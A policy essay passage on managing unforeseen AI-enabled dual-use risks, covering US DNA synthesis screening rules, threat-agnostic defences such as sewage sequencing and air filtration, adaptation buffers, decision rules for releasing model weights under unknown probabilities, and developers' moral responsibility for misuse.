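Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. After scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002, private companies took the first steps against misuse and developed screening software (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). In 2006 a US advisory board urged the government to make federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen. The government acted on this advice 18 years later, according to *Is that DNA dangerous*. In May 2025 it decided to revise or replace the resulting framework.

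The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

- Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides and report the orders they flag.
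- A benchtop synthesiser, which makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised.
- Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years.

The eight-year rule is particularly useful against unforeseen dangers because investigators could search old orders for a new danger once scientists recognise it. A model provider could search old conversations in the same way, but Anthropic normally keeps conversations with its Fable models for only 30 days. DNA orders are also less private than chatbot conversations, so there are fewer objections to keeping them.

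Most cases will still depend on the list of sequences of concern, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers were also to start catching sequences with dangerous functions on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. A rule based on function covers more than a list, but suppliers can't follow it without a reliable way to determine what a sequence does.

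The new US policy on synthetic DNA does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays criticism from biosecurity experts who spoke to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt thinks the policy will make misuse harder but finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall notes that it applies only to new synthesisers, not to the many already in laboratories. Drew Endy doubts that NIST will receive enough money for the work.

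Evidence from the voluntary system suggests that screening needs enforcement. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order of concern from a fictitious organisation. Gammack blames competition, because a supplier that skips screening saves money and may win the order. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend the requirements. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of US DNA companies signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the signatories).

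The UK, the EU and New Zealand have put forward similar guidance or legislation, but *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* finds that these measures too concentrate on sequences from known pathogens. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that published information should not let an attacker work out which suppliers are careless. Withholding this information is sensible, but it makes it harder for the public to check whether suppliers have improved.

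### Defences that don't need a name

Some protections reduce the harm from a technology after people have built it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use the term adaptation for reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has already spread to a given extent. They consider it increasingly important because restricting the technology gets harder as the number of developers grows. Unlike a vaccine, the forms of adaptation described below largely don't require a named threat.

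**Sequencing sewage.** Infected people shed genetic material from viruses and bacteria into sewage. Laboratories can sequence a sample of all the genetic material in it and look for any fragment whose share keeps growing from week to week. A spreading pathogen would produce this pattern even if nobody had seen it before. In 2022, Smruthi Karthikeyan and colleagues reported that they had detected new variants of the Covid virus in San Diego's sewage up to 14 days before clinical sequencing did. If infections double every three days, a response that starts 14 days earlier has about one twenty-fifth as many infections to contain.

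But the San Diego team was looking for a virus it already knew. Searching for anything that grows is harder, because a new virus may be a tiny fraction of the genetic material in sewage, and laboratories may have to read a huge amount of it to notice the virus. The method also misses poisons, which do not multiply, and diseases that leave little trace in sewage. It only provides a warning, which is useless if nobody can act on it.

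**Cleaning the air.** A fine filter traps particles regardless of which germ they carry. In a Cambridge hospital during the Covid pandemic, Andrew Conway Morris and colleagues tested machines that combined filters with ultraviolet light. On one ward, they found the virus in the air on all five days of testing before the machines ran, on none of the five days while they ran, and on four of five days afterwards. They also detected 48 other pathogens before filtration and two during it, although nobody had adjusted the machines for any of them.

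The team measured genetic material in the air, so the results do not show how many infections the machines prevented. Filters also do not protect against germs that spread through food, water or touch. A particle filter lets gases through, so it would not stop the vapour of a new nerve agent unless it also contained a material such as activated carbon.

**Protective equipment.** An N95 respirator must stop at least 95% of test particles, but it protects only people who have one and wear it properly. In a trial in rural Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave villagers free masks and encouraged their use. Proper mask-wearing rose from about 13% to 42%, and villages that received surgical masks had about 11% fewer symptomatic Covid infections confirmed by blood tests. Stockpiling respirators might achieve more, since they filter better than surgical masks. People would still need to know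 when to put them on, which makes early warning from sewage monitoring more valuable. Like air filters that capture particles, N95 respirators don't stop gases.

**Hardening software.** Attackers often exploit flaws that let a program read or write parts of a computer's memory that it shouldn't. Developers can prevent most of these flaws by using programming languages that check memory access, such as Rust. This also blocks attacks that nobody has invented yet, if they depend on such a flaw. Google reported in 2024 that memory flaws had fallen over five years from 76% of Android's security vulnerabilities to 24%, as its programmers wrote more new code in safer languages.

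Safer programming languages do not prevent logic errors, stolen passwords or staff being tricked. Some attacks that exploit these weaknesses cause unusual activity, and *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes AI systems that learn normal activity and respond to deviations. Such a system could catch an unknown attack, but it may miss an attacker who behaves like an ordinary employee, and harmless oddities may set off false alarms. Neither approach stops a harmful program that never breaks into a computer, such as MegaSyn, which generated toxic molecules on its owner's own machines.

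### Adaptation buffers

New defences take time to build. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance in leading models and its wide availability. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She argues that keeping a dangerous capability out of people's hands indefinitely is unrealistic, because training a model of a given ability gets much cheaper after the first one. A task that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful home computer only a couple of years later.

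For indirect risk, an attacker also needs time to build the downstream technology. Suppose that open models lag leading ones by *L* months and that building the technology takes another *b* months. Someone names the danger *n* months after the capability first appears, and the defence then takes *d* months. The defence is ready in time if

*n* + *d* ≤ *L* + *b*.

Epoch AI estimated a four-month lag for open models. If building the technology took another 12 months, a figure assumed here for illustration, defenders would have 16 months. The US rule on DNA suppliers needs 29 months from the order of May 2025 to take full effect, even though experts had recommended a similar rule in 2006. A vaccine can be faster. Britain authorised a Covid vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

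| Defence | Time needed | Danger named at once | Danger named after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule on DNA suppliers | 29 months | 13 months late | 19 months late |
| Vaccine, at Covid speed | 11 months | 5 months early | 1 month late |

The vaccine is close to a best case, because scientists had already worked on related viruses and the governments of rich countries paid to speed up development. Even so, most people received their first dose well after the vaccine was authorised. But governments may act faster in an emergency than they did on DNA screening.

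To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay the wide release of a capability or that researchers forecast it earlier, for example through uplift trials. If someone had named the danger a year before the capability appeared, the DNA rule in the example would be only one month late. She does not claim that this strategy will always work, since a new technique might suddenly make already public models much more dangerous, or several threats might arrive at once.

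The buffer gives less protection against the honest user in Hähnel's argument. The chemist with access to a leading hosted model can start on the molecule program without waiting for an open one, so *L* disappears from the calculation. And if nobody names a danger until it has done harm, nobody will use the buffer to prepare specifically for it. The only defences in place would be those that people built for another reason or for no particular threat.

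### Developing defensive technologies first

If such defences take years to develop, one response is to start before the dangerous technologies arrive. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a strategy of this kind, "differential technology development", in which governments and funders would speed up technologies that reduce risk and, where necessary, delay those that increase it. The risk-reducing technologies include defences such as vaccines, technologies that make another technology safer, and safer substitutes that provide the same benefit.

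The order of development matters most when a defence has to be installed widely. For example, putting filters in every school after an outbreak begins would take too long. AI may also help build and install defences. Toner wants developers to use the best models to build better security software and get it into common products before attackers have equally good models. She thinks using stronger models to defend against weaker ones can work to some extent in some cases, but only as one part of the strategy.

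It is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* explains that designed proteins can capture a virus for detection or bind to it as a treatment. The same software might also design new toxins or variants that current diagnostic tests miss. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first. Even a vaccine could encourage a government to use a biological weapon by protecting its own soldiers. Wittmann and colleagues withhold their detailed results from the public as a possible information hazard, because data that help developers repair a screening tool could also help someone defeat it.

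When the attack is unknown, people have to guess whether a technology would help the attacker more than the defender, and they may guess wrong for the same reasons that experts initially misjudged mirror life. A more cautious policy is to favour technologies that would be of little use in almost any attack, such as air filters, respirators and backup copies of hospital records. This policy gives up some powerful defences, including many that depend on advanced biology, but it requires much less foresight.

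### Are these defences really threat-agnostic?

A sceptic can object that each of these defences works against unforeseen threats only within its own domain. An air filter can remove many unknown germs but can't stop a harmful computer program, so someone still has to predict the domain, if not the specific threat. The table assesses four protections against five dangers. Nobody has tested the protections against these cases, so most of the answers are inferred from how the protections work.

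| Danger | DNA screening | Sewage sequencing | Particle filters | Safer programming languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New airborne virus | Only if it resembles a listed one | Yes, once enough people have it | Yes, indoors | No |
| Airborne mirror bacterium | Not by comparing sequences | No | Yes, indoors | No |
| Vapour of a new nerve agent | No | No | No | No |
| Program that exploits an unknown memory flaw | No | No | No | Yes |
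| AI system that manipulates voters | No | No | No | No |

The objection is correct, and the mirror bacterium makes it stronger. Sewage sequencing could miss a mirror bacterium multiplying in a city's sewage, even though it appears to cover every organism. The usual methods rely on natural enzymes, which can't read mirror-image DNA. Sequencing therefore depends on the assumption that life uses ordinary DNA, which was safe until people began planning to make life that doesn't. Particle filters don't depend on that assumption, because they catch a bacterium the same way whatever form its molecules take. Defences that rely on simple physical properties are therefore likely to cover more unforeseen dangers than those that rely on biological ones.

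There are countless possible poisons and germs, but they can reach a person only through the air, food, water, skin, or a wound or bite, so defenders can list the routes even though they can't list the threats. The same is roughly true of computers, where an attack has to come through a network, a device, a supplier or a person with access. Protecting the most important routes would cover a large share of the dangers that could kill many people quickly, including some that nobody has thought of. It would cover far less of the harm that people do through persuasion, surveillance or markets, where there is no physical route to block.

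Recovery measures cover an even wider range of threats. Spare hospital capacity, stored food, tested backups and emergency communications are useful after a pandemic, a cyberattack or a disaster whose cause nobody understands yet. Gronvall supports DNA screening and also wants more money for hospital preparedness and other responses to natural or deliberate pandemics. Recovery measures can't bring back the dead, though, and they would be of limited use against an organism that keeps spreading through the environment.

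## How much restriction is justified when the probabilities are unknown?

Restricting a language model prevents useful work, unlike storing food or testing backups, which only cost money. A developer that withholds a model to prevent a weapon also prevents the medicines and software that people would have made with the model. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the weapon is, which nobody knows when the risk is indirect.

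### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

Decision theorists distinguish several kinds of ignorance. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is, as an insurer does with house fires. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. A developer is in this position with the nerve agent VX, because it knows what VX does but not how likely its model is to help someone make it. Under unawareness, people don't know all the possible outcomes, as with technologies that nobody has conceived of yet.

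The usual rule under risk is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Maximin, which doesn't use probabilities, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Precautionary rules concern the burden of proof. Suzanne Uniacke describes a strict one in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), a collection edited by Brian Rappert and Michael Selgelid. If experts disagree about whether an action will cause serious harm, those who propose it must prove that it won't.

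| Condition | Expected value | Maximin | Strict precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Works | Works, but ignores the known probabilities | Works, but may block actions with a tiny risk |
| Uncertainty | Works only if someone can estimate or limit the probabilities | Works | Works, but the proof may be out of reach |
| Unawareness | Leaves out the missing outcomes | Fails, because the worst outcome may be missing | Demands a proof that nobody can give |

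Michael Smithson points out in the same collection that nearly all formal decision methods assume people know every option and outcome. Maximin also requires this knowledge, even though it seems suited to people who know very little. Withholding a model might also have a terrible outcome that nobody has foreseen, such as an epidemic that the model would have helped to stop.

### Can anyone weigh an indirect risk?

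In *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences*, Miller and Selgelid (2008) make weighing likelihood and value part of any dual-use analysis. In the crudest version, an analyst multiplies the probability of a harmful outcome by its severity and compares the result with the benefits. Hähnel finds this appealing but says it can't be done for context-dependent dual-use assessments, especially those of higher-order risks.

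Miller and Selgelid are less confident about probabilities than this reply suggests. They discuss an Australian experiment in which researchers who wanted to make mice infertile accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The same technique might produce a vaccine-resistant smallpox. They doubt that anyone could realistically have predicted this, and they warn against trusting such predictions too much.

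An example with invented numbers shows how far weighing benefits against risks can guide a decision. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Publication would save 1,000 lives by speeding up medical research, but it might also lead to a weapon that kills a million people. The probability that it does is somewhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and nobody can narrow that range.

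If the benefit is *B*, the loss is *L* and the probability is *p*, the expected value of publishing is *B* − *pL*. This is zero at the break-even probability, *p* = *B*/*L*, or 1 in 1,000. On average, publishing saves a net 900 lives at the lower bound and results in a net loss of 9,000 at the upper bound.

Expected value therefore gives no clear answer, because the range includes the break-even point. According to Smithson, the standard methods for imprecise probabilities offer no basis for a choice in such a case. The developer can still decide by assuming that one of the two bounds is exactly right and estimating the chance that it is the upper one. Publishing is better only if that chance is below 1 in 11. At 5%, the developer should publish, for an expected gain of 405 lives. At 20%, it should not, because publishing would lead to an expected loss of 1,080 lives.

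Under maximin, the developer should withhold the model, because the worst result of publishing is a net loss of 999,000 lives and withholding leaves things as they are. Maximin would give the same answer if the probability of that loss were one in a trillion, which is the main reason to reject it as a general rule. Under strict precaution, the developer should also withhold the model until it proves the model safe. A milder precautionary rule would allow publication once the worst credible estimate of the probability falls to the break-even point of 1 in 1,000. The developer could in principle meet that standard by finding tests or safeguards that lower the estimate from 1 in 100.

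The example partly supports Hähnel, because nobody can calculate the right decision from such a wide range. But weighing does not always require a precise probability. If the range ran from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, publishing would have the higher expected value throughout the range. People may be able to agree on such bounds for a listed technology, and perhaps for an unlisted one. Hähnel is right about unconceived technologies, because people have neither *p* nor *L* for them.

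Hähnel writes that when the unknowns are themselves unknown, the only possible commitment is not to take part in research with an undetermined outcome. He concedes that uncertain outcomes are characteristic of research, so taken literally, his advice would stop most basic science. He also wants to balance awareness of dual use against unnecessary administrative burdens, which requires some of the weighing he rejects.

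Thomas Douglas, another contributor to the 2013 collection, explores a compromise in which people use expected value by default and depart from it only for a good reason. For example, they might prefer an option with a slightly lower expected value because they know its probabilities better. This seems sensible under uncertainty, but an expected-value calculation still can't include outcomes that nobody has thought of.

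### What changes if a release can be reversed?

Suppose the developer keeps the model on its own servers and withdraws it at the first sign of trouble. If withdrawal would prevent a share *r* of catastrophes, the break-even probability becomes *B*/((1 − *r*)*L*). With *r* at 0.9, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, which is the upper bound in the example.

| Rule | Nobody can reverse the release | Withdrawal prevents 90% of catastrophes |
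|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Depends on how likely the upper bound is | Release, with a tie at the upper bound |
| Maximin | Withhold | Withhold |
| Strict precaution | Withhold | Withhold |
| Mild precaution | Withhold | Release, but only just |

Being able to reverse a release is valuable because the developer can respond to a danger it never predicted. But assuming that withdrawal prevents 90% of catastrophes is optimistic for indirect risk, since withdrawal can't undo what people have already built. If it prevented only half, the break-even probability would be 1 in 500, and the expected-value comparison would again be inconclusive. For published weights, which nobody can recall, *r* is close to zero.

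A decision to wait is usually easier to reverse than a decision to publish. Suppose the developer gives the upper bound a 1 in 11 chance, so that publishing now and never publishing both have an expected value of zero. A year of testing would reveal which bound is right, but the delay would reduce the benefit of publishing from 1,000 lives to 900. The developer would then publish only if the lower bound turned out to be right, for a net gain of 800 lives. This has a 10 in 11 chance of happening, so waiting has an expected value of about 727 lives. This is a strong argument for delay when a test can answer the question, but a much weaker one for unconceived technologies, since nobody knows which test to run.

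Most decisions also allow something between free release and a ban. Smithson illustrates the value of a middle option with research that someone might misuse. He gives free research a score of 1 if nobody misuses it and 0 if somebody does. Regulated research scores 0.99 without misuse and 0.1 with it, and prohibition scores about 0.69 in either case. With these scores, free research is best if the odds against misuse are better than 10 to 1, regulation is best between 10 to 1 and 2 to 1, and prohibition is best below 2 to 1.

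Now suppose the odds are 5 to 1 against misuse. If regulation is not available, free research is the better choice, with an expected score of 0.83 against 0.69 for prohibition. If regulation is available, it is the best choice, at 0.84. A government that considers only bans may therefore end up with no protection at all, because a ban scores lower than free research.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

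All of this depends on someone supplying the bounds, and people are bad at it. Smithson reports that when people, including experts, give a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the right answer, the range typically contains it less than half the time. People also underestimate the probability of whatever isn't on a list. In an experiment about why a car might not start, people gave causes a higher probability when the researchers listed them separately than when the same causes fell under "anything else".

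Smithson suggests using this bias. One group of experts would estimate the chance of any harm at all. Another would estimate the chance of each harm on a list that ends with a category for unanticipated ones, and researchers would add up those estimates. The first group's estimate should be lower than the second group's total, so the two would serve as rough lower and upper bounds. The second group would still be guessing about the last category.

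The Good-Turing rule uses data to estimate the chance that the next case will be of a new type. That chance is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of cases seen. The statistician I. J. Good published the rule in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea.

In an invented example, researchers have collected 20 cases in which someone used a language model to build a harmful tool: nine malicious programs, six voice-cloning kits, three tools for forging documents, one program that searches for poisons and one guidance system for drones. If each case were set aside in turn and compared with the other 19, only the poison program and the drone system would look new, because each is the only one of its type. The estimated chance that the next case is of a new type is therefore 2/20, or 10%.

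The rule is attractive because nobody has to name the missing types, but its estimate depends on how people sort the cases. If the nine malicious programs consist of six that lock files, two that steal passwords and one that sabotages factories, an analyst could count them as three types. The sabotage program would then bring the number of types seen only once to three, and the estimate would rise to 15%. The rule also estimates only how often new types appear, not how much harm they do. Because it uses only recorded cases, it leaves out any indirect misuse that nobody traced back to a model.

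The rule assumes that the next case comes from the same source as the earlier ones, so it fails when a more capable model changes that source. Suppose that half of the next cases depend on abilities that older models lacked, and that half of those are of a new type. If the old 10% still holds for the rest, the true chance of a new type is 30%, but the rule still gives 10% because it uses the 20 old cases. To correct the estimate, the developer would have to know what people will do with the new abilities, which is what it wanted to find out. The rule may be more useful for a model that has been in service for a while without major changes.

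### The case against restriction

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that analysts should assess marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology, such as search engines. They asked analysts to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, provide evidence of what the model adds, and consider how easily people could defend themselves against that added risk. They found that earlier studies of misuse had often skipped some of these steps.

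The argument is sound, so *p* in the worked example has to be the added probability. If the attacker would have succeeded with textbooks anyway, publishing the model does not cause the catastrophe. But a developer that counts only the added risk also has to count only the added benefit. If an existing open model already provides 90% of the help to medical researchers and 90% of the help to attackers, both sides of the calculation shrink to a tenth and the decision stays the same.

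Small increases in risk can also add up. If ten developers in a row each compare a new model with the previous one, as Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, and each model adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, every developer can report a small increase while the total rises by half a percentage point. The developers may also face what Smithson calls a social dilemma, where each gains by going ahead but all would be better off if everyone held back. His example is two countries deciding whether to destroy their smallpox stocks. A developer cannot solve such a dilemma by analyzing its own marginal risk, because the solution requires an agreement or rule that binds all the developers.

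Nobody can estimate the marginal risk of a technology that hasn't been conceived of, because the first step is to identify the threat. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that people who want restrictions should have to provide the evidence. Strict precaution instead requires the developer to prove safety. Neither side can provide such evidence for a danger that nobody has conceived of, so whoever assigns the burden of proof in effect decides whether to impose restrictions.

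Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They want governments to build resilience, meaning society's ability to cope with harm, rather than try to keep AI out of the wrong hands. They consider restrictions hard to enforce and warn that concentrating AI in a few organisations creates single points of failure. They also point out that a model lacks context about how its output will be used. It can't distinguish a persuasive email written to sell something from one written to commit fraud, so they favour defences that act later, such as email filters.

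This may be the best argument against relying on restriction for indirect risk. The chemist's model lacks context in the same way, and many forms of resilience work without anyone naming the danger or estimating its probability. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust policies based on estimated probabilities of an AI catastrophe, and their distrust seems justified for technologies nobody has conceived of yet.

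Still, resilience and restriction can work together. In the worked example, defences that halved the number of deaths would raise the break-even probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, which is still only a fifth of the upper bound. A temporary restriction can also give people time to install those defences. The concern about concentrated power is much stronger when a restriction has no end date.

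The most serious worry is that a danger nobody can name could justify any restriction. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people means eight deaths on average, and anyone who also counts future generations can make that figure as large as they like. An official could use this reasoning to ban encryption or a rival's product, and nobody could refute it, because it contains no testable claim. Williams-Jones warns that people already use the idea of dual use to justify broad restrictions without careful analysis. In his view, this protects institutions more than researchers or the public.

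A model that might lead to an unimagined weapon might also lead to an unimagined cure, and ignorance alone gives no reason to expect one more than the other. Supporters of restriction can answer that extinction is permanent, while a delayed cure usually still arrives. That difference matters, but the cure would come too late for people who die during the delay.

These points count heavily against permanent restrictions based on unnamed dangers, but less against temporary ones that impose little burden. Williams-Jones favours a proportional response, in which greater risks justify stronger oversight. Nobody can measure an unnamed danger, so a proportional rule would have to depend on something observable, such as a sharp rise in a model's general scientific ability or an irreversible release. A government could also let each restriction expire unless someone presents new evidence for it. OpenAI's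 early restriction on Astra is a poor precedent for anything broader, because it concerned a named danger.

### Is a developer to blame for a misuse nobody foresaw?

A developer might weigh all of this carefully, release a model, and later learn that someone used it to build a weapon nobody had imagined. Whether the developer deserves moral blame is a separate question from its legal liability.

One defence is that other people's uses are not the developer's concern. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) discusses a version of this view that he calls scientific isolationism, which is roughly that scientists may decide what knowledge to create or spread without morally appraising its likely uses. The defence would sound odd from a company that already tests its models for misuse and advertises what customers can do with them.

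The doctrine of double effect offers a more demanding defence. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who used the distinction between intended and foreseen effects to explain how killing in self-defence could be permissible. In the traditional form that Uniacke sets out, a person may cause a bad effect that they foresee if they meet four conditions:

1. The act itself is good or at least morally neutral.
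2. The person does not intend the bad effect.
3. The good effect comes directly from the act, not from the bad effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to compensate for the bad one.

A developer whose model helps the chemist write a medicine program easily meets the first three conditions. The fourth is a problem because the developer has to compare the benefit with a harm of unknown size. Hähnel thinks the doctrine can guide the ethics of dual use, partly because it gives reasoning about consequences a limited role. Yet he has also said that the comparison the fourth condition requires is not possible for higher-order risks. He asks whether the doctrine still applies when the danger lies in the technology and nobody knows when it will appear, but he doesn't fully resolve the problem.

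Uniacke is more cautious about applying the doctrine of double effect. The bad effect is direct and almost certain in typical cases of double effect, but in dual-use cases it is usually indirect, its probability is often unknown, and it depends on another person's choice. She takes a narrower account of responsibility from the doctrine. On this account, people have to answer for what someone else does if they could reasonably have foreseen it and provided the means or the opportunity. They also have a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent that harm.

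Because the developer provided some of the means, a lot depends on what it could reasonably have foreseen. One of Uniacke's examples is a bartender who takes care but knows that sooner or later a customer will drive home drunk and may kill someone. The bartender can't predict who or when, but still has to take the possibility seriously. A developer similarly knows that, among millions of users, some will probably build something harmful. But the bartender knows what kind of harm to expect and can stop serving someone who is drunk, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may know only that some kind of harm is likely.

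That general knowledge seems too vague to justify blame for the particular weapon, but it does justify blame for neglecting precautions that make sense whatever the danger turns out to be, such as looking for new risks and keeping the ability to withdraw the model. Uniacke presents her two conditions as sufficient for responsibility, not necessary, so a developer can't clear itself merely by showing that it did not foresee the weapon. If it failed to foresee the weapon because it decided not to look, its ignorance is part of what it did wrong.

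A developer's responsibility also changes once someone reports the danger, because if it then keeps offering the same help, it does so foreseeing the harm. A developer that has published its model's weights can do little in response to a report, but it could have foreseen this loss of control when it published them.
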